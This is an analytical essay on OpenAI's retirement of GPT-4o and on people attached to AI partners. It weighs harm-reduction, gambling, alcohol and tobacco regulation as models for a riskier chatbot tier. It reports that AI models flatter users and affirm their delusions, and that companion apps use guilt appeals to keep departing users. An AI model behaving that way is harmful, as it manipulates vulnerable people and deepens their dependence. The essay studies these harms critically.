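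In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the most popular place for people to move their AI partners, according to PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a new home*. One user, who had moved a companion called Rowan there and was publishing instructions for others, said that after the August removal "we couldn't live like that", always waiting for the next one. Anthropic retires models too, so moving to Claude doesn't rule out another removal. Fans held a funeral for Claude 3, which ended with a mock resurrection, less than two weeks before GPT-5's launch, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

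The more worrying destinations are services with fewer safeguards. Nastia's *Best ChatGPT 4o Alternative*, an advertisement for an "uncensored" companion app, appealed to people who had lost GPT-4o and claimed, without giving evidence, that they were choosing Nastia. Users can also download open-weight models and run them on their own computers, where no company can route a dangerous conversation elsewhere or withdraw the model. It is unknown how many people did either. Wu found that only 2.3% of #keep4o posts were mainly about alternatives, but people who had left for another service had less reason to keep posting.

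The replay test by Moore and colleagues gives some idea of how many would have to choose badly for the withdrawal to backfire. GPT-4o gave delusional replies 50.3% of the time, GPT-5.4 15.6%, and one version of Grok about 70%. Suppose everyone who lost GPT-4o moved to one of the other two. If x is the share who chose Grok, the average rate stays the same when

15.6 + 54.4x = 50.3,

which gives x = 0.64. So nearly two thirds would have to choose the worse model before delusional replies became more common overall. That seems unlikely, though the people at greatest risk may be the most likely to look for a model that agrees with them. Some will also stop using chatbots. A quarter of the Character.AI users who answered the second survey had done so within about a year, without anyone taking the app away.

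GPT-4o has not completely disappeared. A list OpenAI published for developers in November 2026 still includes two versions, from August and November 2024, and gives 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for both. A third, from May 2024, was due to shut down on 23 October, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. ChatGPT's subscribers lost a different version from these three.

Developers got three months' notice of the January shutdown, although OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or legal compliance requires less. They also got three months' notice before OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the version that matched the one in ChatGPT, while ChatGPT subscribers got fifteen days. OpenAI therefore gave businesses that might need to rewrite some software about six times as much notice as people who might be losing what they regarded as a partner.

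### How far the comparison with heroin goes

GPT-5 resembles methadone, a safer substitute that suits most people but not everyone. If some users did badly on GPT-5 and better on GPT-4o, the heroin trials suggest that it could be right to give them GPT-4o, even though it is more dangerous on average. A company following the trials would offer GPT-4o only to long-term users who had given GPT-5 a proper try.

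OpenAI's paid tier, however, let any new subscriber select GPT-4o, including people who had never used it and had nothing to withdraw from. This matters because attachment often begins by accident. Of the posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied, 10.2% described a relationship that grew out of something else, such as work, while 6.5% described looking for a companion on purpose. A subscriber who chose GPT-4o for help with a novel could therefore become attached to it and be hurt when it was later removed.

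Supervision also differs. Clinic staff can withhold a dose from a drowsy patient or treat an overdose, while ChatGPT's router could only change which model replied.

The two suppliers also have different reasons for wanting people to stay. NAOMI counted staying in treatment as a success because the likely alternative was street heroin. A publicly funded clinic has no financial reason to make its patients more dependent, whereas OpenAI earned fees from subscribers who stayed.

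Charging for access also fits badly with harm reduction. If losing GPT-4o was dangerous, it was dangerous for free users too, but in August 2025 OpenAI restored the model only to paying users. One member of the Reddit community wrote of applying for a 13-hour shift to earn enough to "get my baby back". Similarly, a drug clinic that treated only patients who could afford a monthly fee would leave the others to buy drugs on the street.

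### Four ways to end access, or not

OpenAI could have removed GPT-4o at once and for good, removed it after giving notice, kept it in a closed tier for existing users and gradually wound that tier down, or gone on selling it. The table applies the higher estimate of harm, 16 per 100,000 a year, to 500,000 users. It assumes that harm falls in proportion to use, and it leaves out any harm caused by losing the model.

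| Policy | Extra serious harms from continued use | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate removal | None | None |
| Three months' notice, with use unchanged | About 20 | None, if sign-ups close at once |
| Closed tier, with use falling steadily to zero over six months | About 20 | None |
| Permanent sale | About 80 every year | Anyone who pays |

At the lower estimate, every figure is a tenth as large. Notice or a taper is worthwhile if it prevents more than about 20 serious harms from sudden removal, which is 1 for every 25,000 users, or 1 for every 250,000 at the lower estimate. Nobody knows the real number, but the rise in suicidal language after sudden changes makes it plausible that some such harms occur. Immediate removal is hard to justify unless the model is dangerous enough that a few more weeks matter. The flattering update of April 2025 was such a case, and OpenAI withdrew it within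 days, before many people had time to grow attached to it.

Some direct evidence supports giving users notice. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which a warning before the end of an immersive AI conversation reduced people's feelings of loss, especially among the more attached. Their own analysis found no difference in immediate distress between changes with and without adequate notice, but depressive language rose more over the following days when notice was inadequate. Besides a date, users probably need practical help, such as a way to export their conversations or try the replacement while the old model is still available. Only 8 of the 30 companies' changes came with such help.

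*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of five companion forums, found that no major platform had deliberately designed an ending. Its proposals include a clear explanation of whether the change is permanent, a chance to say goodbye, and a gradual "sunset mode", according to *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a summary on OpenAI's developer forum.

Replika has tried a closed tier. Seven weeks after removing erotic role-play, it let people who had joined before 1 February 2023 return to the original version, but did not offer that version to new customers. This protected the people who had lost the feature without adding new users who could lose it later, although Replika set no end date. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale in 2026, when business and university customers kept GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, seven weeks after everyone else lost it.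 OpenAI did not give this extension to the individual subscribers who had pleaded for one.

A tapering tier for GPT-4o could have admitted only people who had used the model regularly before August 2025, whether or not they paid. OpenAI could have run it at no profit, kept the router on, and lowered the daily limit each month until an end date announced at the start. OpenAI restored the model in August 2025 partly to give people time to move their work, but it set no end date.

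Nobody has shown that gradually reducing access to a chatbot is gentler than ending it all at once. Character.AI first limited users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day and then removed it, and some were still very distressed. A daily limit might make some people think about the chatbot more. OpenAI could have compared the two approaches by gradually reducing some volunteers' access, ending others' on a fixed date, and checking on both groups for several months.

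Selling the model indefinitely postpones the pain of an ending but makes any later ending worse. Naito argues that once many people are attached to a model, it becomes very hard to make changes for their safety. The company will eventually want to stop running an old model, and every month of open sale adds to the number of people who will grieve when it does.

A few users might still need an exception. Heroin clinics do not set a fixed discharge date for patients who are doing well and would probably relapse if discharged, and some of the disabled people in Duchesne and Xu's survey may have been in a similar position. If such a person had honestly tried the alternatives and was worse off with each, harm reduction would favour letting them keep GPT-4o, with someone checking regularly that it was still helping.

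## What do the rules on gambling, tobacco and alcohol suggest?

If a company let a few dependent users keep a riskier model, somebody would have to set the terms and check that the users were all right. Governments have long done this for products that some adults enjoy and others cannot control their use of. Their rules vary widely, as does the strength of the evidence that the rules work.

### Scotland's minimum price for alcohol

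On 1 May 2018 Scotland made it illegal to sell alcohol for less than 50p a unit, which in Britain is 10 ml of pure alcohol. A supermarket can absorb a tax by accepting a smaller profit, but it cannot sell below a legal minimum price. The policy mainly affects cheap drink, which the heaviest drinkers buy the most of. *Public health impacts of increasing the minimum unit price for alcohol* (Holmes, Morris and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the heaviest group bought 58% of their alcohol for under 60p a unit, compared with 28% for moderate drinkers.

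Wyper, Mackay and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact of alcohol minimum unit pricing on deaths and hospitalisations*, compared Scotland with England, which had no minimum price, from 2012 to the end of 2020. They estimate that Scotland's minimum price reduced deaths wholly caused by alcohol by 13.4%, or about 156 a year, with a margin of error from 69 to 243. The clearest reductions were in the poorest 40% of areas. Hospital admissions fell by 4.1%, which could be due to chance. The estimates assume that England is a good guide to what would have happened in Scotland without the policy, and the researchers had to adjust for the pandemic in the last ten months. The evidence is still much better than the evidence for most of the rules below.

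The policy may have done less for people who were already dependent. Buykx, Perkins and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of Scotland's minimum unit pricing for alcohol policy*, interviewed 706 people in treatment in Scotland and northern England. The share of the Scottish group whose average price was under 50p a unit fell from 60.6% to 6.3%, so the law changed what they paid. But they drank an average of 187.5 units a week before the change, 168 a few months after it and 192 about a year after that. The Institute of Alcohol Studies (2022) reports that 20% of people entering treatment cut their other spending. For some, this meant spending less on food and utility bills, according to the BBC's *Minimum unit price not changing alcoholics' habits*.

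Those interviews could easily have missed a modest fall in drinking, because the researchers planned a sample large enough to detect a 20% reduction and recruited fewer people than they wanted. Wyper and colleagues also found 23% fewer deaths from alcohol dependence syndrome. Holmes and colleagues argue that deaths from dependence and liver disease could have fallen so quickly only if people who were already ill drank less.

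Inflation weakens a price floor unless the government keeps raising it. Scotland raised its minimum price per unit of alcohol from 50p to 65p in September 2024, when about 63p was needed to restore the 2018 value. Holmes and colleagues' model predicts 12% less drinking at 65p than at 50p, but with both prices in constant money. In 2018 prices, the actual rise was roughly from 40p to 52p, for which the model's figures imply a fall in drinking of about 4%. National Records of Scotland's *Alcohol-specific deaths 2025* (2026) reports 1,152 such deaths in Scotland in 2025, 3% fewer than the year before. The Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Alcohol-specific deaths rise in England in 2025* (2026) reports that England's rose to 7,776. One year's figures are not enough to tell how much of that difference is due to price.

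A flat subscription does the opposite of a minimum unit price. Someone who pays $20 a month and talks to GPT-4o for two hours pays $10 an hour, while someone who talks to it for 200 hours pays 10 cents an hour. OpenAI could have charged by the message instead, but then some dependent users might have paid more, talked just as much and gone without other things.

### Limits on stakes and losses

In April 2025 Britain limited stakes on online slot games to £5 a spin, and in May it lowered the limit to £2 for people aged 18 to 24. The UK government's *New £2 maximum stake for under 25s playing online slots* calls these games one of the most addictive forms of gambling and links them to large losses and long sessions.

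The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) compares January to March 2026 with the same months a year earlier, before the limits. Players lost £773 million on slots in the 2026 period, up 12%. They made 7% more spins, so the average loss per spin rose by about 5%. Sessions longer than an hour fell by 12%, but some companies had changed how they measured a session, which may explain part of the fall.

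Total losses grew despite the limits. They might have grown even faster without them, but there is no comparison group to test this. A large improvement for the few people who used to bet £50 a spin can also be invisible in an average. The Gambling Commission has commissioned a formal evaluation and expects the first findings by the end of 2026.

A stake limit also does not cap the total loss. If a game keeps 5% of what people bet, someone who makes 600 spins an hour at £5 each loses £150 an hour on average and can keep playing all night.

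In Norway, Norsk Tipping, a state company with a monopoly on most legal gambling, limits each customer's total losses to 20,000 kroner a month, or 2,000 for customers under 20, according to Public Gaming's *Norsk Tipping lowers the loss limit for customers*. Players must also choose their own limit before they start. Gaming Intelligence reported that the average choice was 3,600 kroner, less than a fifth of the maximum, so the compulsory cap probably affects few people.

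The number of problem gamblers in Norway fell from about 55,000 in 2019 to about 23,000 in 2022, according to Vixio's *Norwegian Problem Gamblers Halved, Report Says*. But Norway took several measures in those years. *Gambling problems halved in Norway thanks to successful policy*, from Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, lists tighter loss limits alongside restrictions on marketing and the blocking of payments to foreign gambling sites. Norway banned foreign companies' advertising in 2021, and an official at the Norwegian regulator credited the measures against foreign companies. The period also included the pandemic. The figures are better evidence for the whole package than for any one measure.

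Gamblers can get round a limit by going elsewhere. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* reports a survey of 2,352 Norsk Tipping customers, which found that very few did so after reaching their limit and that four fifths approved of having one. This is encouraging, though people may not admit to a state company's researchers that they use illegal sites. Limits elsewhere in Europe are easier to get round. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* describes a German limit on sports betting of €1,000 a month across all licensed companies. It also describes a Belgian limit of €200 a week that applies to each website separately, so a Belgian with accounts on five websites could deposit €1,000 a week.

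The monopoly makes Norway's limits easier to enforce, because one company can see almost all of a customer's legal gambling. It may also have reduced gambling independently of the limits. *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* found that the share of Norwegians who gambled fell fastest from 2005 to 2007, when the state was taking slot machines away from private operators. But participation also fell in Sweden and Denmark over a longer period, so other causes may have contributed.

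### Self-exclusion, financial checks and VIP schemes

A self-exclusion register lets people ban themselves from gambling. Britain's register, GAMSTOP, covers every online gambling company with a British licence. One registration shuts a person out of all of them for at least six months, and they cannot cancel the ban early. The register's effect is hard to measure because people who sign up have already decided to stop. Håkansson and Widinghoff (2020), in *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion*, surveyed online gamblers in Sweden, which has a similar register, and found that a substantial minority of those who had excluded themselves had gambled anyway.

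Unlike self-exclusion, financial checks don't depend on the gambler recognising the problem. In July 2026 the Gambling Commission decided to make the largest online gambling companies check the credit records of customers who deposit unusually large amounts. Rhodes (2026), in *Financial risk assessments update*, explains that the first stage will apply to most people who deposit more than £5,000 in 24 hours, after subtracting withdrawals. The final thresholds will be £1,000 in a day or £3,000 in 90 days for people aged 25 and over, and lower for younger people. Fewer than 3% of accounts would need a check.

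The checks have not begun, so nobody knows whether they reduce harm. The pilot showed only that they are practical, since credit agencies could assess 97% of the relevant customers without asking for documents. A company that finds debt problems may respond by sending less marketing or helping the customer set a limit, and in the early stages the regulator will not punish companies that do nothing. The industry's trade body told Gaming Intelligence it was "deeply disappointed and frustrated". Critics also worry that checks will drive people to illegal sites.

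Rhodes reports that high-spending customers are two to five times as likely as other people to have defaulted on a debt in the past year. The British regulator therefore looks more closely at customers who make large payments, whereas OpenAI required only payment for access to GPT-4o.

VIP schemes do the opposite of a financial check by giving bonuses, gifts and a personal account manager to people who lose a lot. They are lucrative because losses are concentrated in a small group of customers, as *Concentration of gambling spending by product type* found in Norway. Since October 2020, British companies have had to check that customers can afford to gamble, and look for signs of harm, before making them VIPs. The Gambling Commission said membership had by then fallen by about 70% in a year, but that figure doesn't measure how many people were spared from harm.

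Evidence on advertising restrictions is also thin. Problem gambling in Norway fell after the country banned advertising by foreign companies, but other measures also came before the fall. The University of Bremen's *Online gambling player protection measures insufficient* calls for more pilot projects and evaluations of advertising restrictions.

### Prescriptions and the end of tobacco sales

When a product requires a prescription, a professional decides whether each buyer should have it. Australia has tried this outside supervised drug treatment, with nicotine vapes. In 2021 it began requiring a prescription for all of them, but many people went on buying them illegally. Since October 2024, where state law allows, pharmacists have been able to sell weaker vapes to adults without a prescription after talking to them. If honest buyers find the legal route too much trouble, illegal sellers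 can end up with most of the trade.

Britain has chosen to end tobacco sales gradually. The UK government's *Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law* (2026) confirms that the bill became law on 29 April 2026. From 1 January 2027, shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, however old they become. It will also be an offence for an adult to buy it for them, according to the NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024). As of early December 2026, the sales ban has not started, so there is no evidence of its effect.

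The law resembles the closed tier that Replika offered, because existing adult customers keep their access and new ones cannot join. The oldest people it covers turn 18 on the day it starts, so nobody who can legally buy cigarettes now will lose that right. But by 2047 a shop will have to serve one 38-year-old and refuse another born a day later. Bentley (2026), in *A new generation of the same old nicotine policy mistakes*, objects that such bans undermine adult freedom and ignore the failures of past prohibitions. The first objection is strong on Mill's principles, since a 38-year-old who understands smoking is the sort of person he wanted to leave alone. The best answer is Conly's point that most smokers wish they had never started.

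### Why a payment or signature is not enough

None of these systems treats payment or a signature as sufficient protection. A British gambler cannot sign a form to bet £50 a spin on an online slot, and a Scottish drinker cannot opt out of the minimum price. Sellers have duties that customers cannot waive, and better information does not remove the need for these duties. *Gambling Commission Research Says Available Information Is Not Informed Choice* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the British regulator's research found a gap between information being available and players feeling informed.

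Yet nearly all of these systems leave the product on sale. The British tobacco law is the main exception, but it exempts people who can already buy tobacco. Governments accept some harm because many people want the product and a ban drives the most determined customers to sellers who follow no rules.

By this standard, OpenAI's arrangement for GPT-4o had one unusually strong feature, the router, which could intervene in the middle of a conversation. The arrangement was otherwise weak, because it had no cap on use and no way for users to ban themselves from one model while keeping ChatGPT, and no one outside the company had the power to inspect the results.

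But these rules may be a poor model for chatbots. Governments adopted many of them after decades of research on alcohol, tobacco and gambling, while the evidence on GPT-4o is recent and patchy. The case for copying them also seems weaker if heavy use of a chatbot is not an addiction.

### Is heavy chatbot use an addiction?

The World Health Organization's list of diseases includes gambling disorder and gaming disorder, but no equivalent for chatbots. In both disorders, a person loses control over the activity, puts it ahead of the rest of life and continues despite the damage, usually for a year or more. *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior* (Tørdal, Leino and Pallesen, 2025) similarly describes problem gambling as compulsive and persistent despite its consequences.

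Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?*, think chatbot addiction may exist. They argue that personalised answers, emotional validation and instant rewards can lead people to use a chatbot more and more and to neglect other things, as happens in known addictions. They call for research and do not report new data.

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) reply to this line of research in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*. They counted at least four questionnaires for "ChatGPT addiction", all based on the criteria for drug problems. Such questionnaires can lead researchers to classify enthusiastic users as ill, because someone who uses ChatGPT more each month and would miss it badly may simply find it useful at work. The three argue that nobody had convincingly shown that heavy users lose control, suffer distress and function worse as a result, and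 they warn against needless treatment and excessive regulation.

The sceptics have the stronger case so far. The trial by Fang and colleagues linked heavier use to more problematic use but could not show which caused which. Some people may still lose control, even if the evidence for a general disorder is weak. Allan Brooks spent 300 hours with GPT-4o over three weeks, or more than 14 hours a day. A clinician might reasonably ask whether he was addicted or was working on what he believed was a great discovery. A usage limit might help in either case, but if the belief drove his use, only a less flattering model would address the cause.

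Regulators can act without a diagnosis of addiction. Scotland's minimum alcohol price and Britain's limits on gambling stakes apply to everyone, whether or not they are addicted. But these policies need evidence of harm, and the size of the harm from GPT-4o is still unknown. That favours starting with rules that are cheap and easy to reverse.

### How a chatbot differs from a drink or a slot machine

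A chatbot calls for stricter rules than a product like whisky, which is the same for every buyer, because it adapts to its user and can learn when that person tends to be lonely. It can also generate arguments for its own use, so users should set or change their limits through a process that doesn't involve the model.

Chatbots can give real help, which calls for looser rules than those on gambling, tobacco and alcohol. Someone may be confiding suicidal thoughts to a chatbot when they reach a time limit, and a hard cut-off could be dangerous, unlike ending a session on a slot machine. The company could switch the person to the safer default model and let the conversation continue, an option casinos and off-licences don't have.

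Chatbot use also has no standard dose like a unit of alcohol, which means much the same for everyone. An hour spent editing a report is a very different exposure from an hour spent being told one is a prophet, so a single limit would be too tight for some users and too loose for others. *One size does not fit all* raises the same objection to uniform gambling limits and proposes basing them on income. Chatbots have no obvious counterpart to income, which is an argument for letting users choose their own limits rather than imposing a low cap on everyone.

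An AI company can change its model remotely at any time. OpenAI needed only about 24 hours to undo the April 2025 update, whereas a distiller cannot remove a contaminant from bottles already sold. A regulator has less need to ban a product that its maker can repair so quickly. But an update can make a model worse just as quickly, and a user who agreed to the risks of GPT-4o in January might have been using a rather different model by May. The company should therefore have to test each update to a riskier model and ask users to agree again if the risks have changed.

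### Rules for a riskier tier

| Rule | Closest precedent | Tried on a chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| No advertising | Norway's ban on foreign gambling adverts | Apparently not as a legal rule |
| Usage limit set in advance | Norsk Tipping's personal loss limit | Partly, through break reminders and caps for minors |
| Self-exclusion | GAMSTOP | No shared register appears to exist |
| No retention offers | Britain's conditions on VIP schemes | Apparently only proposed |
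| Licence with reporting duties | Britain's gambling licences | California requires some reporting; the licence is only a proposal |

An advertising ban would place little burden on users or the company. People who already want the riskier model could find it in a settings page, where the company could still describe it accurately. The company could not promote the model as a companion or show it to users who had never asked for it. The ban would do little for people already attached to the model, but it might reduce the number who become attached by accident.

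Each user could set a weekly limit on hours before starting. Users could lower the limit immediately, but an increase would take effect only after a week. If Brooks had chosen two hours a day and kept to it, his 300 hours would have been 42. It is unknown whether that would have been few enough. Companies have tried parts of this approach. ChatGPT began suggesting breaks during long sessions in August 2025, and Character.AI temporarily capped minors' daily chat time. Neither measure let adults commit to a limit in advance, and neither company seems to have published evidence that its measure reduced harm.

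Self-exclusion from one model would be simple to build. A user could ask OpenAI to hide GPT-4o for six months while keeping access to the rest of ChatGPT. A register covering several companies would protect people better, but the companies would have to share the names on it, and a list of people who fear they are too attached to a chatbot would be extremely sensitive. Starting within each company makes sense.

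A ban on retention offers would stop a company from offering a discount or a free month to a customer who tries to cancel. For a chatbot, the ban should also cover what the model says. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that popular companion apps often responded to a goodbye with guilt appeals or hints about what the user would miss. On a riskier tier, the model could reply to "I'm going to stop using you" with a goodbye and the location of the cancel button.

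A licence would give these rules force, because a regulator could take it away. To keep the licence, the company would report how many people used the riskier model and for how long, how often the model answered badly compared with the default, and how many serious incidents the company knew of. OpenAI has published some estimates of this kind voluntarily, and California's chatbot law will require reports on suicide prevention. The regulator should define the measures itself, because companies may change their own. In Britain, several companies changed how they counted the length of slot sessions in the first year of the stake limits, when the public most needed a reliable comparison.

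A strict licence could also send users to unlicensed companies. Norway dealt with this by blocking payments to foreign gambling sites, but that wouldn't work for a free model that someone runs on their own laptop, because there is no payment to block. The licensed version would have to stay good enough, and easy enough to get, that most people who wanted a riskier model would still choose it.

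## Do paywalls select the most vulnerable users?

Charging for GPT-4o may have protected vulnerable people or concentrated them among its users. Which of these happened depends on the selection effect, the difference between the people who get past an access restriction and the population they come from.

A price may screen out vulnerable people. Many teenagers have no bank card, casual users won't pay, and people in crisis are often short of money. But a price may also select people who pay because they are attached to a model. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, one user told the company to "put 4o behind a 10k a month subscription" and see how badly people needed it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models*. Whether someone paid that much would depend on their wealth at least as much as their need, and even paying $20 depends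 a little on both.

### An example with a million users

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000,000 people use a chatbot and 2% of them are vulnerable, meaning the riskier version could seriously harm them. Of the vulnerable users, 15% subscribe, compared with 3% of everyone else. Among subscribers, 10% of the vulnerable and 2% of the others choose the riskier version.

| Group | Vulnerable | Others | Vulnerable share |
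|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 20,000 | 980,000 | 2% |
| Subscribers | 3,000 | 29,400 | 9.3% |
| Subscribers who choose the riskier version | 300 | 588 | 33.8% |

The number of vulnerable people falls because most of them, like most people, never subscribe or never choose the riskier version, but their share rises because others drop out at a higher rate. Initially there is 1 vulnerable user for every 49 others. Vulnerable users are five times as likely to subscribe, so among subscribers there are 5 for every 49 others. Vulnerable subscribers are also five times as likely to choose the riskier version, so among its users there are 25 for every 49 others.

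So a defender of the paywall can correctly say that it keeps the riskier version away from 98.5% of vulnerable users, and a critic can correctly say that a third of the people using that version are vulnerable. Suppose the riskier version seriously harms 1 in 100 vulnerable users a year and nobody else. It would harm 200 people a year if it were the default for everyone, but only 3 if it were behind the paywall. However, the paywall would raise the average risk to a person using it from 20 in 100,000 to 338 in 100,000.

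The rough range given earlier, 1.6 to 16 extra serious harms per 100,000 users a year, was calculated as if GPT-4o's users showed signs of suicidal planning as often as ChatGPT's users in general. If selection were as strong as in this example, the range for the paid tier would be about 27 to 270.

The fee causes only part of the concentration of vulnerable users. If the company also let free users choose the riskier version, and they chose it at the same rates as subscribers, 2,000 of its 21,600 users would be vulnerable, or 9.3%. Adding the fee cuts the number of vulnerable users to 300 but raises their share to 34%. Under these assumptions, offering the riskier version for a fee does less total harm than offering it for free, but more than withdrawing it.

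The result reverses if vulnerable people are poor enough. If they subscribe at 1% instead of 15%, the fee does screen them out, leaving them under 1% of subscribers. They still make up 3.3% of the people using the riskier version, because they remain likelier to choose it. Their share of that group would fall below the original 2% only if they subscribed at less than 0.6%, a fifth of the rate for everyone else.

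Choosing GPT-4o probably selected for attachment more strongly than paying for ChatGPT did. People subscribe to write code, make images or avoid usage limits. Few would have opened a submenu for GPT-4o in every new chat unless they particularly liked it.

### What gambling accounts show

Gambling offers the best evidence on whether heavy payers are vulnerable, because researchers have studied both spending and harm. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* analysed a year of transactions from about 140,000 British accounts with seven companies. The top 10% of gamblers supplied 79% of revenue and the top 5% just over two thirds, according to Vixio's *UK Study Affirms Online Gambling Dependence On High-Rollers*. But account records show only what people lost, and a rich person can lose thousands of pounds without coming to harm.

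*Gambling consumption and harm* (Kesaite, Wardle and Rossow, 2023) reports that 2.8% of the gamblers in a Finnish survey had a gambling problem, and that they accounted for 18.8% of spending. Half of all spending came from the 4.2% of gamblers who spent the most, and 29% of those top spenders had a gambling problem.

This looks a lot like the invented example. A gate that admitted only the top spenders would raise the share of problem gamblers from 2.8% to 29%. It would also keep out more than half of all problem gamblers, because only 46% of them were top spenders. By these figures, a problem gambler was about 15 times as likely as anyone else to be a top spender.

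The Finnish figures rely on people's memory of what they spent, and gamblers tend to remember this poorly. In one Australian test, 514 customers of a betting site estimated how much they had won or lost over the previous 30 days, and only 4.1% came within 10% of the true figure. Kesaite and colleagues report on a study that avoids this problem by matching customers' account records to their answers on a screening questionnaire. It attributed over 70% of online casino revenue to people with gambling problems, although its sample included only customers who had answered the questionnaire.

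British VIP schemes show the same two facts together. The Gambling Commission estimated that about 3,760 of some 47,000 VIP customers were likely to be problem gamblers, according to Racing Post's *Bookmakers could face ban on VIP status for big-spending customers*. That is 8% of the VIPs, but only about 2.3% of all online problem gamblers. Someone worried about the schemes could cite the first figure and someone defending them the second. (The 8% comes from a small sample of VIPs who had taken a screening test, as SBC News (2020) pointed out, so it could easily be wrong by several points.)

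Lack of money does not reliably stop people from spending heavily. In Britain, 25% of losses on online gaming (slots, casino games and bingo) came from the most deprived fifth of areas and 15% from the least deprived fifth, according to NatCen, a social research institute. Income did affect how much people lost, since the average loss per account was about a third higher in the least deprived areas, but the most deprived areas had more than twice as many accounts. *Gambling among indebted individuals* used bank records to study people already in debt, and the top 5% lost an average of €77,422 in a year. Some of them presumably fell into debt because they gambled, so the study can't show that debt leads to heavy gambling, but it does show that people in debt can still gamble heavily.

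If people can lose that much while in debt, $20 a month will not exclude many determined adults, though it may exclude many who are less determined. Gambling is also an imperfect comparison, because a gambler's losses are both the payment and much of the harm. A chatbot subscription costs the same whether the user is well or ill, so we can infer much less about a person from the fact that they pay for one.

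### Flat fees and prices per unit

The effect of a price also depends on what the seller charges for. Unlike Scotland's minimum price for alcohol, a flat subscription selects for heavy use. Suppose two equally wealthy people each value an hour with a chatbot at $1, but one would use it for 10 hours a month and the other for 60. At $20 a month, only the second subscribes. If heavy use goes with dependence, the fee also partly selects for dependence.

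An hourly price would not sort them this way, because both would pay 50 cents an hour and neither would pay $2.

### Does heavy use come first?

If paying users are lonelier or more dependent than free users, there are at least three possible reasons. Lonely people may be more willing to pay. Heavy use may both make people lonely and lead them to subscribe because they exceed the free plan's limits. The paid plan itself may also make users lonelier or more dependent by removing limits that had kept their use down.

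These explanations call for different remedies. If vulnerable people seek out the paid tier, a company could try to identify them when they sign up, but that check would miss anyone who becomes vulnerable by using the tier. The invented example leaves out this second group because it treats vulnerability as fixed, so the number of vulnerable people can only fall at each gate. If 5% of the 588 other users became dependent after several months of unlimited conversation, about 29 more people would be in difficulty, and no entry test could have identified them.

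Researchers have had the same difficulty with online gambling. People who gamble online report more problems than people who gamble in person, which could mean that online games are more harmful or that people with problems prefer them. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* describes one study that tried to separate these explanations statistically and concluded that gambling online was safer than gambling in person, perhaps because players could see what they had spent and set limits. One study does not settle the matter, but it shows that even a strong raw correlation can run in the opposite direction from the causal effect.

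Evidence also suggests that the product matters. When Norway stopped slot machines from accepting banknotes, teenagers gambled less often and fewer of them had gambling problems, according to a study that Kesaite and colleagues reviewed. The change made it harder to put money into the machines without changing who the customers were, although other things may have changed in Norway at the same time.

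In a four-week chatbot trial by Fang and colleagues, heavier users had worse outcomes. Participants' loneliness at the start was by far the best predictor of their loneliness at the end, which suggests that much of the difference already existed. But participants randomly assigned an engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those assigned text, so a company's design choices can increase use. It is unclear whether an extra two minutes a day harms anyone, and no participant in the trial averaged even half an hour a day.

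### Evidence on people who pay for chatbots

No published study appears to compare paying and free users of any chatbot on loneliness, distress or dependence, and none measures these among GPT-4o's subscribers. The indirect evidence suggests that payment selects for attachment much more strongly than for distress.

In the closest study, *Loneliness to consumption intention* (Yao, Tian and Kim, 2026), 393 adults in China who used AI companion apps at least twice a week completed a survey in May 2026. About two thirds had paid for something in an app, and half said they mainly used the apps for comfort or to relieve loneliness. The survey measured how willing they were to pay for features that would improve the experience, such as premium or personalised services.

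Lonelier people were more willing to pay, but the correlation was only 0.23, compared with 0.59 for emotional attachment to the AI. Once the researchers accounted for attachment, loneliness had no significant direct link with willingness to pay, which suggests that loneliness without attachment doesn't make people more willing to pay.

These correlations give some idea of how strong selection might be. In the invented example, 3.2% of users subscribe. If the scores follow bell curves and the same correlations hold among ChatGPT's users, the loneliest 2% of users would be about three times as likely as everyone else to be among the 3.2% most willing to pay, and the most attached 2% would be about 11 times as likely. The example's ratio of five falls between the two, so it is not absurd.

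This is only a rough check. Companion apps sell a relationship, but most people probably buy ChatGPT for other reasons, so the real ratios should be smaller. Yao and colleagues measured what people said they would pay, not what they spent. They also asked everything in one questionnaire, so people who tend to agree with every statement would strengthen the correlations, though the researchers' tests suggest this effect was small.

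OpenAI's research suggests weaker selection. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) compared the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode with a random sample of its users. In a survey with 4,076 responses, the heaviest users were only slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend or to be upset by changes to its personality. But software that checked conversations for emotional signs found some of them more than twice as often among the heaviest users.

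Phang and colleagues looked at about 6,000 heavy users who mostly wrote in English and found that emotional use was rare even for most of them. Most showed a typical sign of emotional use in fewer than 1% of their conversations or never. In the top tenth, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in over half of their conversations. A fee that selected only for heavy use would therefore admit many people whose use was mostly not emotional. Picking out the top tenth would take a more specific criterion, such as choosing GPT-4o over its successor.

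General surveys also find fairly modest links between distress and use. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* surveyed 20,847 people and found that the odds of at least moderate depression were 30% higher among those who used AI every day. If 20% of other people were depressed to that degree, about 24.5% of daily users would be. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* found a stronger link between distress and using AI for mental health support. American adults with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 71% higher odds of using it this way.

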